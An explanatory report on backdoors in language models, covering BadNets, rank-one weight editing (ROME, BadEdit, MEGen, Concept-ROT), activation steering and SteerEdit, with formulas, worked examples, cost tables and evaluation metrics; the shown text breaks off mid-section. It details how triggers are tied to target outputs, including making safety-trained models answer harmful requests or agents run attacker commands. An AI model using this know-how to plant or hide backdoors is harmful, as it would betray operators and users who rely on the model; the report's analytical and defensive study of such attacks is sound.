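# Low-overhead backdoors: how cheap changes to an AI model give an attacker control of its outputs, and what stops them

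## What a low-overhead backdoor is and how it is measured

A backdoor in an AI model is a hidden change that makes the model produce an output an attacker chose in advance when a particular cue, called the trigger, appears in its input. Without the trigger, the model works normally. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a patch in an image or a condition such as a date. The chosen output is called the target output or, in much of the literature, the "payload". Backdoors matter to anyone who runs a model that somebody else trained, altered or passed on, because a backdoored model passes ordinary tests, which almost never contain the trigger.

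*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a harmless example. Khilar fine-tuned small open language models (trained finished models a little further) to answer questions about capital cities. Users in the training examples often suggest an answer, and the model learns to give the right one regardless. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and thinks it is Quito, the model answers Lima. In a fraction of the examples, Khilar put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changed the answer to agree with the user. The resulting model still answers Lima to the ordinary question, but it answers Quito when the phrase comes first. A tester who did not know the phrase would have to guess it from a vocabulary of about fifty thousand word pieces, in any combination.

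### Two kinds of cost

"Low-overhead" can refer to either of two kinds of overhead. Insertion overhead is the data, computing time, memory and access the attacker needs to plant the backdoor once. Run-time overhead is the extra computation, memory or text the altered model needs every time it runs. Whoever operates the model has to supply these extra run-time resources, and might notice them.

The oldest method was easy to use once planted, but planting it required retraining the whole network. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) as the first backdoor poisoning attack in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The researchers copied a share of the training images from a set of handwritten digits, added a bright pixel or small pattern to the corner of each copy, and changed the labels. They then retrained the network on the originals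 and copies together. In one version, they trained the network to label every marked digit as one higher than its true value. It mislabelled over 99% of marked digits as intended, while its error on clean digits was 0.48%, against 0.50% for a network trained only on clean images. In a test on road signs, a sticker the size of a Post-it note made the network classify 90% to 94% of marked stop signs as speed limits, and its average accuracy on clean signs stayed within three points of the original.

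Gu and colleagues also described a simpler design, with two copies of the network, one with the labels changed, and a third network that detects the trigger and chooses between their answers. The user would then be running three networks instead of one, and the architecture would differ from the one that, in their scenario, the user specifies. So they hid the trigger detector in the existing weights, where it adds no computation at run time. To do this, the attacker needed control of the entire training run, and poisoned images made up about a tenth of the data even in the sparser experiments they report.

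Several later methods reduce the work needed to insert a backdoor. *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks by how much of the model the attacker trains. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning freezes the weights and trains a small add-on. In LoRA, a common variant, the add-on to a weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and a LoRA of rank 8, the attacker trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.4%. The last group of attacks trains nothing and puts malicious instructions or worked examples into the prompt. These attacks take almost no work to insert, but their run-time overhead is not low because the model has to process the extra text at every use.

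Some methods have low overhead on both measures. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) rewrite fewer than ten neurons of a finished model without changing the code that runs it, so the altered model does the same amount of computation as before.

The resources needed to insert a backdoor can also partly replace one another. In *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a clean "student" model on feedback from a backdoored "teacher", using only 10 triggered examples alongside 1,000 clean ones. The backdoor had barely transferred after eight passes through the data, but after sixteen it worked 67% of the time. In that setting, the attacker needs less data, but somebody, quite possibly the victim, uses more computing time.

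### What "targeted" means

Gu and colleagues call an attack targeted if the attacker specifies exactly what the network outputs on a triggered input, and untargeted if any wrong answer will do. For an image classifier, the target is a label. For language models, which produce open-ended text, "targeted" has come to have two additional meanings.

The attacker's target output can be an exact string. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks on language models, includes an attack in which the trigger makes the model answer a harmless request with a fixed refusal message. In the attacks by Zeng and colleagues, the string is a command. Their models act as agents, meaning that surrounding software extracts commands from the model's text and executes them. The attack fails if the command is in the wrong format, because the software ignores it.

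The target can also be a kind of behaviour. Luo and colleagues plant backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. They describe the target as "harmful behavior rather than a fixed output sequence", so thousands of different responses would count as success. Another of the benchmark's tasks, making what a model says about a company more positive or more negative, also has this kind of target.

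Attacks that merely degrade output are a different matter. In an untargeted version of the road-sign experiment, Gu and colleagues trained the network to give marked signs a random wrong label, and its accuracy on them fell to 1.3%. That is still a backdoor in the loose sense, since a trigger controls it, but the attacker gets only failure out of it. What NIST calls availability poisoning has no trigger at all and makes the model worse on everything. NIST notes that standard performance monitoring usually catches it, which is exactly the check that a targeted backdoor passes. (NIST also uses "targeted poisoning" for attacks that change the output on a few particular inputs without any trigger. This report does not use the word that way.)

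### Who can make the change

A data contributor can add text or images to someone else's training set, but has no access to the weights and no control over how the training run uses the data. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) finds that research on fine-tuning attacks most often assumes an attacker with this level of access. A customer who uploads examples to a commercial fine-tuning service has much the same access, but can also query the resulting model.

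Someone who redistributes a model has access to far more of it. Zeng and colleagues point out that the copy of an open model people run is often a compressed, fine-tuned or merged version from a public hub, and whoever uploaded it could have altered any of its files. These files include the weights and can also include the computation graph, which is the ordered list of operations that turns input and weights into output, and the chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. The redistributor does not control the machine on which the victim runs the model. The defender has the files and can compare them with a reference model, the original trusted copy, if one exists.

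An insider with write access at the developer can make the same changes before release. This is worse for the defender in one respect, because the tampered copy is then the official one and there may be no clean version outside the company to compare it with.

A hosting provider runs the model on its own machines and can alter the weights, the code or the prompt at any time, while the customer sees only outputs. NIST mentions the related risk that a cloud service training a model for a customer could modify the model's structure.

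After a backdoor is planted, its trigger still has to reach the model. NIST describes backdoor poisoning as needing control over both the training data and the later inputs. This is true when the trigger is a sticker on a stop sign. It is less true of language-model agents, where Zeng and colleagues use triggers such as a repository name in the user's request or a host name in a tool's output, which a victim can supply without the attacker's help.

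### Measuring a backdoor

Three numbers describe how well a backdoor works. Let $M$ be the suspect model and $M_0$ the reference model. Let $D$ be a set of test inputs, $x^{+}$ the input $x$ with the trigger added, and $Y(x)$ the set of outputs that count as the target. For a chosen label or string, $Y(x)$ has one member; for a chosen behaviour it contains every response that shows the behaviour. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that produce the target output:

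$$\text{ASR} = \frac{|\{x \in D : M(x^{+}) \in Y(x)\}|}{|D|}$$

The false-trigger rate is the same count with the trigger left out:

$$\text{False-trigger rate} = \frac{|\{x \in D : M(x) \in Y(x)\}|}{|D|}$$

The change in clean performance compares the two models' scores $C$ on ordinary tasks without the trigger:

$$\Delta C = C(M) - C(M_0)$$

$D$ should exclude inputs whose correct output is already the target output, because they inflate the first two rates. Clean performance is usually measured by accuracy, or by a benchmark score for open-ended text. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) instead uses a "performance drop rate", which should be large on triggered inputs and small on clean ones.

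The following example shows why the success rate is not enough by itself. Three imaginary models each answer 1,000 questions about capitals, once with the trigger and once without it. Every question includes a wrong suggestion from the user, and the target output is agreement with the user.

| Model | ASR | False-trigger rate | Clean accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3% | 3% | 88% | n/a |
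| Backdoored | 97% | 4% | 87% | −1 point |
| Always agrees with the user | 100% | 100% | 0% | −88 points |

A model that always agrees has a perfect success rate, but it is useless to an attacker because its owner would soon discard it.

*Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) proposes subtracting the clean model's success rate from the backdoored model's. It reports that much of the success of attacks triggered by writing style or sentence structure did not come from the backdoor. The subtraction is a good idea, but it doesn't fix the problem in the table. The always-agreeing model still scores 97 points and the real backdoor 94, and only the other two columns tell them apart.

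How much the subtraction matters depends on the target behaviour. In BackdoorLLM, Li and colleagues also tested unmodified models. An unmodified Mistral-7B gave the target refusal message on 0.25% of triggered inputs, so the 92% it reached after a BadNets-style attack is nearly all due to the backdoor. On a sentiment task, the unmodified model already gave the target output on 51% of triggered inputs. On harmful requests, where the target was compliance, it complied 83% of the time because its safety training was weak. The same attack raised that figure to 90%, a gain of under seven points.

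Papers also differ in what they count as success when a backdoor targets a behaviour. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) counts any non-refusal of a harmful request, whereas Luo and colleagues count harmful responses. A rambling answer that neither refuses nor helps would count as a success only under the first measure.

Inputs that resemble the trigger can cause false triggering. In *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested a film-review classifier whose trigger was a long sentence about having watched the film with friends at a nearby cinema last weekend. The backdoor did very well on the usual two measures, as the full sentence worked 95.97% of the time and clean accuracy was within a tenth of a point of the original. But the fragment "I have watched this movie with my friends" also set it off 94.41% of the time, and real reviewers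 write things like that. The paper's "false triggered rate" is an average over such fragments, so it is narrower than the false-trigger rate defined above, which covers all inputs without the trigger.

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), for example, reports all three numbers. Its backdoors succeeded on more than 94% of 1,000 triggered queries in every set-up and lowered scores on a conversation benchmark by less than 1%. On 5,000 ordinary queries, one-word triggers misfired at rates of 0.8% to 1.2%, and triggers of two or more words at 0.3% or less. At a service handling a million queries a day, even a 0.3% rate would mean 3,000 misfires daily.

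### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and most low-overhead backdoors alter one identifiable part of one.

The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Khilar's model splits "Quartz ledger:" into four tokens: "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which starts the residual stream at that position. Each of the model's layers in turn reads the vector and adds something to it, so what an early layer adds remains available to later layers unless they cancel it out.

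Attention heads move information between positions. Each head gives every token it can see a weight and copies information from the heavily weighted ones. In Yang and colleagues' clean film-review classifier, adding the trigger sentence changed these weights little. In the backdoored version, the position that decides the label gave nearly all its weight to the trigger sentence. Even a fragment of that sentence drew a large share, which probably explains the misfires.

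The MLP layer works on one position at a time. It consists of thousands of neurons, and its output is the sum of what they each add:

$$\text{MLP}(h) = \sum_n a_n(h)\, w_n, \qquad a_n(h) = \text{silu}(g_n \cdot h)\,(u_n \cdot h)$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream after rescaling, and $g_n$, $u_n$ and $w_n$ are the weights of neuron $n$. The product $g_n \cdot h$ measures how well the stream matches the pattern stored in $g_n$. The function $\text{silu}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$ acts as a soft gate. It returns almost exactly 10 at $z = 10$ and about −0.0005 at $z = -10$. The neuron adds its output vector $w_n$ to the stream, scaled by $a_n(h)$, which is close to zero when the gate is shut. So a neuron is roughly a rule of the form "if this pattern is present, add this vector", which is also the form of a backdoor.

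After the last layer, the model compares the residual stream with a vector for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. To force a particular label, an attacker has to raise one token's score above the rest at a single step. To force a chosen string, the attacker has to make the right token win at every step. A behaviour such as refusing or agreeing doesn't depend much on any single token, so the attacker looks for a steering direction, a vector that shifts the model towards that behaviour when added to the residual stream.

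## Linking a trigger to an output by editing a few weight matrices

Model editing takes little compute and can make a trigger raise the target token's score. Researchers developed it to correct single facts in a trained model. They calculate a change to one or a few weight matrices and add it, instead of training the model on many examples. An attacker can use the same calculation to insert the false "fact" that the target output follows the trigger.

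### The MLP matrix as a memory

In the MLP formula above, $a_n(h)$ is how strongly neuron $n$ fires. The list of these numbers is called the key, $k$. If the output vectors $w_n$ are the columns of a matrix $W$, the layer's output is $Wk$, which is called the value, $v$. So $W$ works like a lookup table that takes a pattern of firing neurons and returns the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. But all the entries in this table share the numbers in $W$, so editing one entry can have side effects on others.

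Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, built ROME (rank-one model editing) on this view. They first looked for where a model retrieves facts. They gave GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, 1,000 factual statements and scrambled the subject of each with random noise. Then they restored parts of the model's internal activity one at a time to see which brought back the right answer. Restoring a middle MLP layer's output at the last token of the subject's name raised the right answer's probability by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, while restoring attention output there raised it by only 1.6 points. They concluded that middle MLP layers retrieve stored facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name.

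An edit then needs a key and a value. To find the key, Meng and colleagues run the model on 50 short random texts followed by the subject's name and average the keys at its last token, so that the result depends little on the preceding words. To find the value, they leave the weights alone and search for the output vector that makes the new answer most likely. A penalty keeps the model's general idea of the subject from drifting. The new matrix is

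$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^{\top}C^{-1}}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}$$

Here $W$ is the old matrix, $W'$ is the new one, $k$ is the key, and $v$ is the value it should now produce. The old output for that key is $Wk$, so the edit has to add $v - Wk$ to it. $k^{\top}$ is the key written as a row. $C^{-1}$ is the inverse of $C = KK^{\top}$, where the columns of $K$ are keys from ordinary text, so $C$ reflects how strongly neurons fire and which ones fire together. Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from Wikipedia articles. The denominator is a single number that scales the change so that $W'k$ equals $v$ exactly.

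Many matrices send $k$ to $v$. This one has the smallest total squared change in output over the ordinary keys. The method is "rank-one" because the whole change is one column vector multiplied by one row vector. For any input $x$ to the matrix, it works out as

$$W'x = Wx + s(x)\,(v - Wk), \qquad s(x) = \frac{k^{\top}C^{-1}x}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}$$

Every input therefore gets the same added vector, multiplied by its overlap $s(x)$ with the edited key.

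### A worked example

Take a layer with two neurons and a residual stream of two numbers. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, so the layer passes each key through unchanged and ordinary text uses the two neurons equally and independently. The attacker wants the key $(1, 0)$ to produce $(0, 3)$. The old output is $(1, 0)$, so the vector to add is $(-1, 3)$, and the new matrix is

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

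| Input | Overlap with the key | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 3) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 2.6) |

Once the attacker has $k$ and $v$, the edit takes one calculation and no training of the weights. In GPT-2 XL, the matrix has 1,600 rows and 6,400 columns, or about 10.2 million numbers, but two vectors with a total of 8,000 numbers fully describe the change. The model stays the same size, so the edit adds no computation at run time.

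The last row shows the side effect on an input that is not the trigger. Because $(0.6, 0.8)$ partly resembles the trigger's key, it gets 60% of the change.

$C$ determines where these side effects fall. Suppose ordinary text uses the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ ten times as heavily as the direction at right angles to it. Then

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 4.24 & 4.32 \\ 4.32 & 6.76 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the overlap of $(0.6, 0.8)$ with the key drops from 0.6 to 0.09. But the overlap of $(0, 1)$, which the first edit left alone, goes from 0 to −0.64, and its output becomes roughly $(0.64, -0.92)$. The edit now protects common inputs at the expense of rare ones. That is a good trade for an attacker, because ordinary tests consist mostly of common inputs.

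A real layer has thousands of neurons, so two unrelated keys usually overlap much less than in this example. Meng and colleagues measured the effect of the remaining overlap by inserting 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The false answer became more likely than the true one every time, and in 96.4% of cases when they reworded the question. On similar subjects, where the true answer should still be more likely, it was so 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer on the same facts reduced that figure to 40.4%.

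Researchers disagree about whether the edit changes a fact. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) argues that the edited associations look more like brittle patterns of token expression than factual knowledge. Meng and colleagues themselves found that edits work in only one direction, so changing what the model says about the Space Needle doesn't change what it says about Seattle's landmarks. These limits matter less to an attacker, who only needs one token pattern to lead to another, than to somebody who wants to correct a model's beliefs. However, *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how the edit's rank-one form can help defenders identify the edited layer.

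### From one fact to a backdoor

A subject's name has a fairly stable key, but a backdoor trigger has to work in the middle of any film review or news story, and the surrounding text changes which neurons fire when the model reads the trigger. So a single key can't cover all of these contexts.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BadEdit*, get round this by using several key-value pairs for one trigger. Their attacker downloads a clean open model and collects 15 examples of the target task, which can come from a public dataset or a chatbot. A copy of each example gets the trigger at a random position and the target output as its answer. For each copy, the attacker records the key at the trigger's position and searches for a value that makes the target output likely. The clean examples supply further pairs that link ordinary inputs to their correct answers, so that the edit does not damage the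 task it is meant to hijack. The change to a matrix is then

$$\Delta = R_bK_b^{\top}(C+K_bK_b^{\top})^{-1} + R_cK_c^{\top}(C+K_cK_c^{\top})^{-1}$$

The columns of $K_b$ are the keys for the trigger, and those of $R_b$ are the differences between the wanted values and the current outputs. $K_c$ and $R_c$ are the same things for the clean examples, and $C$ is again the record of ordinary keys. (Li and colleagues swap the names that Meng and colleagues give to the layer's two matrices, but both papers edit the second one, which turns keys into values.)

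ROME requires the edited matrix to fit the new pair exactly, while this formula only adds the new pairs to the data the matrix should fit, so the result is a compromise between them and the existing data. With the numbers from the first worked example and no clean examples, one trigger pair would move the output halfway to its target, from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.5, 1.5)$. Fifteen pairs with the same key would move it fifteen sixteenths of the way. In practice the keys differ, and their average effect has to be strong enough to work in contexts the attacker never tried.

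Two further steps make the edit more stable. Li and colleagues spread the change over three neighbouring layers, so no single matrix has to produce all of it. They also apply it in five small batches, recalculating the keys and values each time, because examples in the same batch can interfere with each other. With some triggers, the attack succeeded much less often when they used only one or two batches.

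They tested the method on GPT-2 XL and on GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights. The trigger was the meaningless string "tq", and there were four tasks. These are the success rates without worked examples in the prompt:

| Task | Target output | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | "Negative" | 100% | 100% |
| News stories, four topics | "Sports" | 99.95% | 100% |
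| A person's mother tongue | "Hungarian" | 99.84% | 99.97% |
| Opinion on a topic | A negative opinion | 96.40% | 96.92% |

The unmodified models gave the target output on less than 0.1% of triggered inputs in the first three tasks and on 5% to 7% in the last, so the edit accounts for nearly all of this success. On the two classification tasks, accuracy on inputs without the trigger stayed within about a percentage point of the original model's.

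That result is weaker evidence than it seems, at least for GPT-2 XL, which labels only 57.8% of film reviews correctly without examples in the prompt. Random guessing would get about half right, so the model had little accuracy to lose. A more convincing test included a few labelled reviews in the prompt, which raised the unmodified model's accuracy to 86.12%. The edited model scored 86.08%, and the trigger still worked every time.

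### What editing saves

Li and colleagues compared the resources BadEdit needs with those needed by three ways of planting the same backdoor through fine-tuning. The BadNets-style baseline trains every weight on poisoned data. LWP trains only some of the layers. Logit Anchoring trains every weight while keeping the model's outputs close to those of a clean model. All three used the full film-review training set, half of it poisoned.

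| Model | Method | Examples | Time (seconds) | GPU memory | ASR on film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | BadNets-style | 67,349 | 7,780 | 60.0 GB | 99.29% |
| GPT-2 XL | LWP | 67,349 | 4,649 | 47.9 GB | 99.76% |
| GPT-2 XL | Logit Anchoring | 67,349 | 8,150 | 63.3 GB | 99.79% |
| GPT-2 XL | BadEdit | 15 | 120 | 10.4 GB | 100% |
| GPT-J | BadNets-style | 67,349 | 16,190 | 70.0 GB | 99.52% |
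| GPT-J | LWP | 67,349 | 13,355 | 54.0 GB | 99.11% |
| GPT-J | Logit Anchoring | 67,349 | 17,300 | 74.3 GB | 100% |
| GPT-J | BadEdit | 15 | 380 | 31.6 GB | 100% |

BadEdit was 39 to 68 times faster than the baselines on GPT-2 XL and 35 to 46 times faster on GPT-J. Practically anyone could run an attack that takes two minutes on a graphics card with 12 GB of memory.

But most of the time saved comes from using less data. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned all of GPT-2 XL on 15 examples, the training took 200 seconds, not much longer than the edit, and the backdoor worked 73.65% of the time. With 1,500 examples, the training took half an hour and the backdoor worked 97.37% of the time. An attacker with 1,500 examples therefore didn't need the two hours or more in the table, and a fairer estimate of the speed-up on this model is perhaps fifteenfold.

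The bigger advantage of editing is that it does less damage. Fine-tuning on poisoned reviews cut the model's score on CoQA, an unrelated question-answering test, by 25% to 29% at every amount of data from 15 examples to the full set. BadEdit lowered the score only from 44.5 to 44.3. A user who tried the fine-tuned model on anything but film reviews would probably notice that something was wrong.

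The reported times probably leave out the time needed to estimate $C$, since Li and colleagues used statistics that an earlier project had computed from 100,000 samples of text. An attacker who uses a popular model can often use ready-made statistics too. The comparison also lacks a LoRA baseline. LoRA needs far less memory than full fine-tuning, so an attacker with limited resources would most likely use it instead.

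### Where the link weakens

The table dates from March 2024, when its two models, GPT-2 XL (2019) and GPT-J (2021), were already old. Li and colleagues also edited Falcon-7B and two Llama 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion weights, and reported success rates between 91.6% and 100%. The larger Llama 2 model needed more examples than GPT-2 XL to reach a high success rate.

A later test went much worse. For their 2026 survey of fine-tuning security, a different group, Li and colleagues, re-ran BadEdit on three newer models with the same trigger and two of the same tasks:

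| Model | ASR on film reviews | ASR on news topics | Clean accuracy, reviews / topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 20.7% | 0% | 61.7% / 28.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.7% | 40.0% | 49.9% / 32.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.9% | 0% | 81.9% / 51.5% |

The survey suggests that newer models are deeper, so later layers dilute an edit to two early ones. But this doesn't fit the layer counts well. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, more than any of the three, and the original two-layer edits worked on Llama 2 models with 32 layers or more. Some of the scores are also hard to interpret, because Llama-3.2-3B does no better than guessing on film reviews even without a trigger. Most likely, BadEdit's recipe doesn't carry over to a new model unless the attacker works out again which layers to edit and how strongly. A figure like "120 seconds" doesn't include that extra work. These results don't show that recent models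 are immune to weight edits in general, since Zeng and colleagues' neuron edits, described in a later section, use a different method.

The choice of trigger mattered even on the old models. With the edit split into two batches, the word "love" worked on 5.66% of film reviews and "beautiful" on none, while a rare string like "mb" worked on all of them. Five batches raised the two common words to 87% and 92%. Li and colleagues think a common word is hard to tie to a single output because the model has already learned many uses for it. In the formula, the word's keys vary more, and many lie close to keys that $C$ protects. This limits the attacker, who would often prefer an ordinary word that a victim might type by accident.

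BadEdit worked less well when the answer was worded differently. It searches for values that make the word "Negative" likely. When Li and colleagues had the models choose between "Positive" and "Bad" instead, the success rate on film reviews fell from 100% to 61% on GPT-2 XL and 58% on GPT-J. Changing "Sports" to "Athlete" lowered the success rate to 96% on GPT-2 XL and 73% on GPT-J. So the edit links the trigger partly to a meaning and partly to a particular token. An attacker who doesn't know exactly which labels the victim's software uses will succeed less often.

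### Free-form output

BadEdit's target outputs are mostly single words. *MEGen* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) is meant to make the model carry out the user's task and also work dangerous content into its reply in fluent prose. Its target output is a suggestive opening phrase, which the model then continues in its own words.

They also changed the trigger. The attacker uses a smaller language model to generate words that would fit into the user's instruction, then keeps the one that least disturbs its grammar, fluency and meaning. The edit takes its key from the trigger and the word or words just before it, so the trigger alone should have less effect elsewhere. Each example then continues with a different piece of the task's text, which gives the edit several contexts.

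In tests by Qiu and colleagues on a 7-billion-weight Llama chat model, the backdoor worked on at least 99.8% of film reviews and news stories and on 91.6% to 98% of articles the model had to summarise. The edits took 37 to 243 seconds and used 5 to 30 examples. The false-trigger rate was at most 1.4% and usually below 0.5%.

More editing examples didn't always help. On factual questions, the success rate was about 94% with 5 to 20 examples but 62.8% with 30. On news stories with worked examples in the prompt, it fell from 98.6% with 5 editing examples to 66.7% with 15, then partly recovered. MEGen puts all its editing examples into one batch, so the drops may come from the same interference that led Li and colleagues to split up BadEdit's edits. Editing did more damage to a second model, Baichuan2-7B. The backdoor worked on 99.8% of film reviews, but clean accuracy dropped from 89.9% to 70.8%.

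Qiu and colleagues also tested 100 wordings of the instruction for each of two tasks, choosing a new trigger and making a new edit for each wording. They report average success rates of 99.2% and 94.5% for the two tasks. This shows that the method can adapt to an instruction the attacker knows in advance, but not that one backdoor works for all 100 wordings.

The looser target makes success harder to define. Qiu and colleagues first searched each output for keywords, then had GPT-4 judge the outputs without them, and finally checked the remaining failures by hand. Because they rechecked only failures, any output wrongly counted as a success in the first two steps stayed in the total. Some outputs contained the whole target phrase and continued from it, some kept only part of its structure, and some dropped the phrase and produced another sort of dangerous content. All three kinds serve an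 attacker who wants a certain theme, but only the first serves an attacker who needs exact words.

This loss of control would be expected as the target text grows longer, because the edit acts where the model reads the trigger, but the model must still choose every later token correctly, with its own previous output as part of the input. If each token had a 99% chance of being correct, a single-token target would succeed 99% of the time, a 20-token target 82%, and a 100-token target 37%. Real probabilities vary from token to token, so this is only a rough guide. BadEdit's results are consistent with this. Its one-word targets succeeded at least 99.8% of the time. Its negative opinions, which were meant to open with "I don't like" and the topic, succeeded about 96% to 97% of the time, even though any negative answer on the topic counted. The tasks also differ in other ways, so length may not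 be the only cause. Still, edits of this kind seem better suited to labels and themes than to the agent commands described earlier, which have to be exact.

### A topic as the trigger

BadEdit and MEGen both need a particular word in the input. *Concept-ROT* (Grimes, Christiani and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a topic, such as computer science, as the trigger. Texts about a topic may not share any one word, but they tend to produce a common component in the model's internal activity. *Concept-ROT* extracts a vector for this component and uses it as the key.

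The overlap that caused the side effect in the worked example helps the attacker here. Each text about computer science partly overlaps with the topic vector and gets a corresponding share of the change, so one key can cover many different inputs. BadEdit, by contrast, needs a separate key for each example context. According to *Concept-ROT*, one edit made from as few as five examples can be enough.

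The target is also broader, because it is a behaviour rather than a fixed string. Grimes and colleagues test whether the topic makes a safety-trained model answer harmful requests that it otherwise refuses. The next section explains how an edit can switch on a behaviour.

A topic trigger gives the attacker less precise control over when the backdoor fires. A string like "tq" is either in the text or not, but a text can be slightly, partly or mostly about computer science, so its overlap with the trigger varies smoothly. The added vector changes the output once that overlap is large enough, but the attacker can set the threshold only approximately, and a question about repairing a printer might fall on either side of it. The relevant false-trigger test therefore uses neighbouring topics, just as Yang and colleagues tested fragments of their trigger sentence. A topic also comes up much more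 often than a nonsense string. This helps an attacker who wants victims to set off the backdoor unaided, but it also gives a tester who tries harmful requests across a range of subjects a fair chance of finding it.

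## Making a trigger switch on a behaviour inside the model

The edits described so far work best when the target output is a word or a theme. To produce a behaviour instead, such as agreeing with the user or answering requests the model should refuse, an attacker can use a steering direction, which pushes the whole answer towards that behaviour, not just its first word.

### Finding a steering direction

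Researchers call the numbers in the residual stream at a given layer "activations". To find the direction for a property such as a topic or a tone, they run the model on two sets of prompts, one with the property and one without it, and average the activations over each set. The steering direction $z$ is the difference between the averages $\mu_{+}$ and $\mu_{-}$, and steering adds a multiple of it to the stream $h$:

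$$z = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha z$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength. Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers. Three prompts about weddings give the activations $(3, 1)$, $(5, 2)$ and $(4, 3)$, which average $(4, 2)$. Three prompts about other things give $(1, 2)$, $(2, 1)$ and $(0, 3)$, which average $(1, 2)$. The difference is $z = (3, 0)$. The second number varies between prompts for reasons unrelated to weddings, so it cancels out.

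Suppose the model has to choose between the words "bride" and "engine", and their scores are the first and second numbers. On a text with activation $(1, 2)$, it picks "bride" 27% of the time. Adding half of $z$ changes the activation to $(2.5, 2)$, which raises the probability of "bride" to 62%. Adding all of $z$ changes the activation to $(4, 2)$, which raises it to 88%.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, steered real models with vectors that each needed only one pair of prompts. With a wedding vector added at the best layer, more than 90% of GPT-2 XL's continuations contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without it. A vector made from "Love" minus "Hate" turned a continuation of "I hate you because" into a declaration of love. For most other topics, steering made the model discuss the topic only 5% to 20%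 more often.

Steering can also damage the text. A vector meant to make the OPT model less toxic lowered its toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112, but its disfluency score rose from 8.9 to 13.8. The same method on Llama-3 had a smaller effect and did little damage. An attacker faces the same trade-off, because weak steering may not change the behaviour and strong steering produces text that users would notice is odd.

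### Steering while the model runs

Wang and Shu (2023), in *Trojan Activation Attack*, used steering against safety training. Their steering vector is the average difference in activations between a safety-trained chat model and a model without that training. They applied it to two chat models, aiming to make them less truthful, more toxic, more biased or more willing to answer harmful requests.

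They also showed that the choice of layer matters. In Llama-2-7B-chat, the activations for refusing and complying answers were mixed together at layer 7 but formed separate clusters at layer 10. Subtracting one behaviour's average activations from the other's gives a useful direction only at layers where the model has already separated the two.

Although this attack is called a trojan, it has no selective trigger, so it isn't a backdoor in the sense used here. Wang and Shu write that arbitrary prompts set it off. Its false-trigger rate is therefore as high as its success rate, and a tester who asked the model a few harmful questions would see the change. To make it a backdoor, the attacker would have to add the vector only when some condition holds.

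Steering adds too little computation to detect by timing the model. GPT-2 XL has a residual stream of 1,600 numbers, so steering one token at one layer takes 1,600 additions. Processing that token takes about 3 billion operations, roughly two for each of the model's 1.5 billion weights. Steering therefore increases the computation by about one part in two million.

The access requirement is much stricter. Wang and Shu assume an attacker who can read a model's internal activity, which anyone can do with an open model, but the attacker must also change that activity each time the victim uses the model. A hosting provider can do this. Someone who shares a model on a public hub has to include the vector as extra code or extra numbers, which a defender could see by comparing the files with those of a reference model.

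### Storing the direction in the weights

*Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (Yin, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerEdit, which deals with both problems by writing the steering direction into the model's existing weights. The attacker needs write access to the weights before deployment, but no control over the machine that later runs the model. Like the earlier weight edits, SteerEdit adds no run-time overhead.

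ROME and BadEdit change an MLP matrix so that the trigger's key returns a value that makes a chosen word likely. SteerEdit instead has the matrix add a steering direction to its normal output, in this case the direction that separates complying from refusing. If $\Delta$ is the change to the matrix, the attacker wants

$$\Delta k = \alpha z \ \text{ for trigger keys}, \qquad \Delta k = 0 \ \text{ for clean keys}$$

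The trigger's key varies with its context, so no edit satisfies the first condition exactly every time. A standard formula gives the best compromise in one calculation, with a penalty on large changes.

The second condition is the null-space constraint. The null space of a set of keys consists of all directions at right angles to every key in the set. If the edit responds only to those directions, it adds nothing for any of those keys. *AlphaEdit* (2024) had already used the constraint to stop corrections to a model's facts from disturbing its other knowledge.

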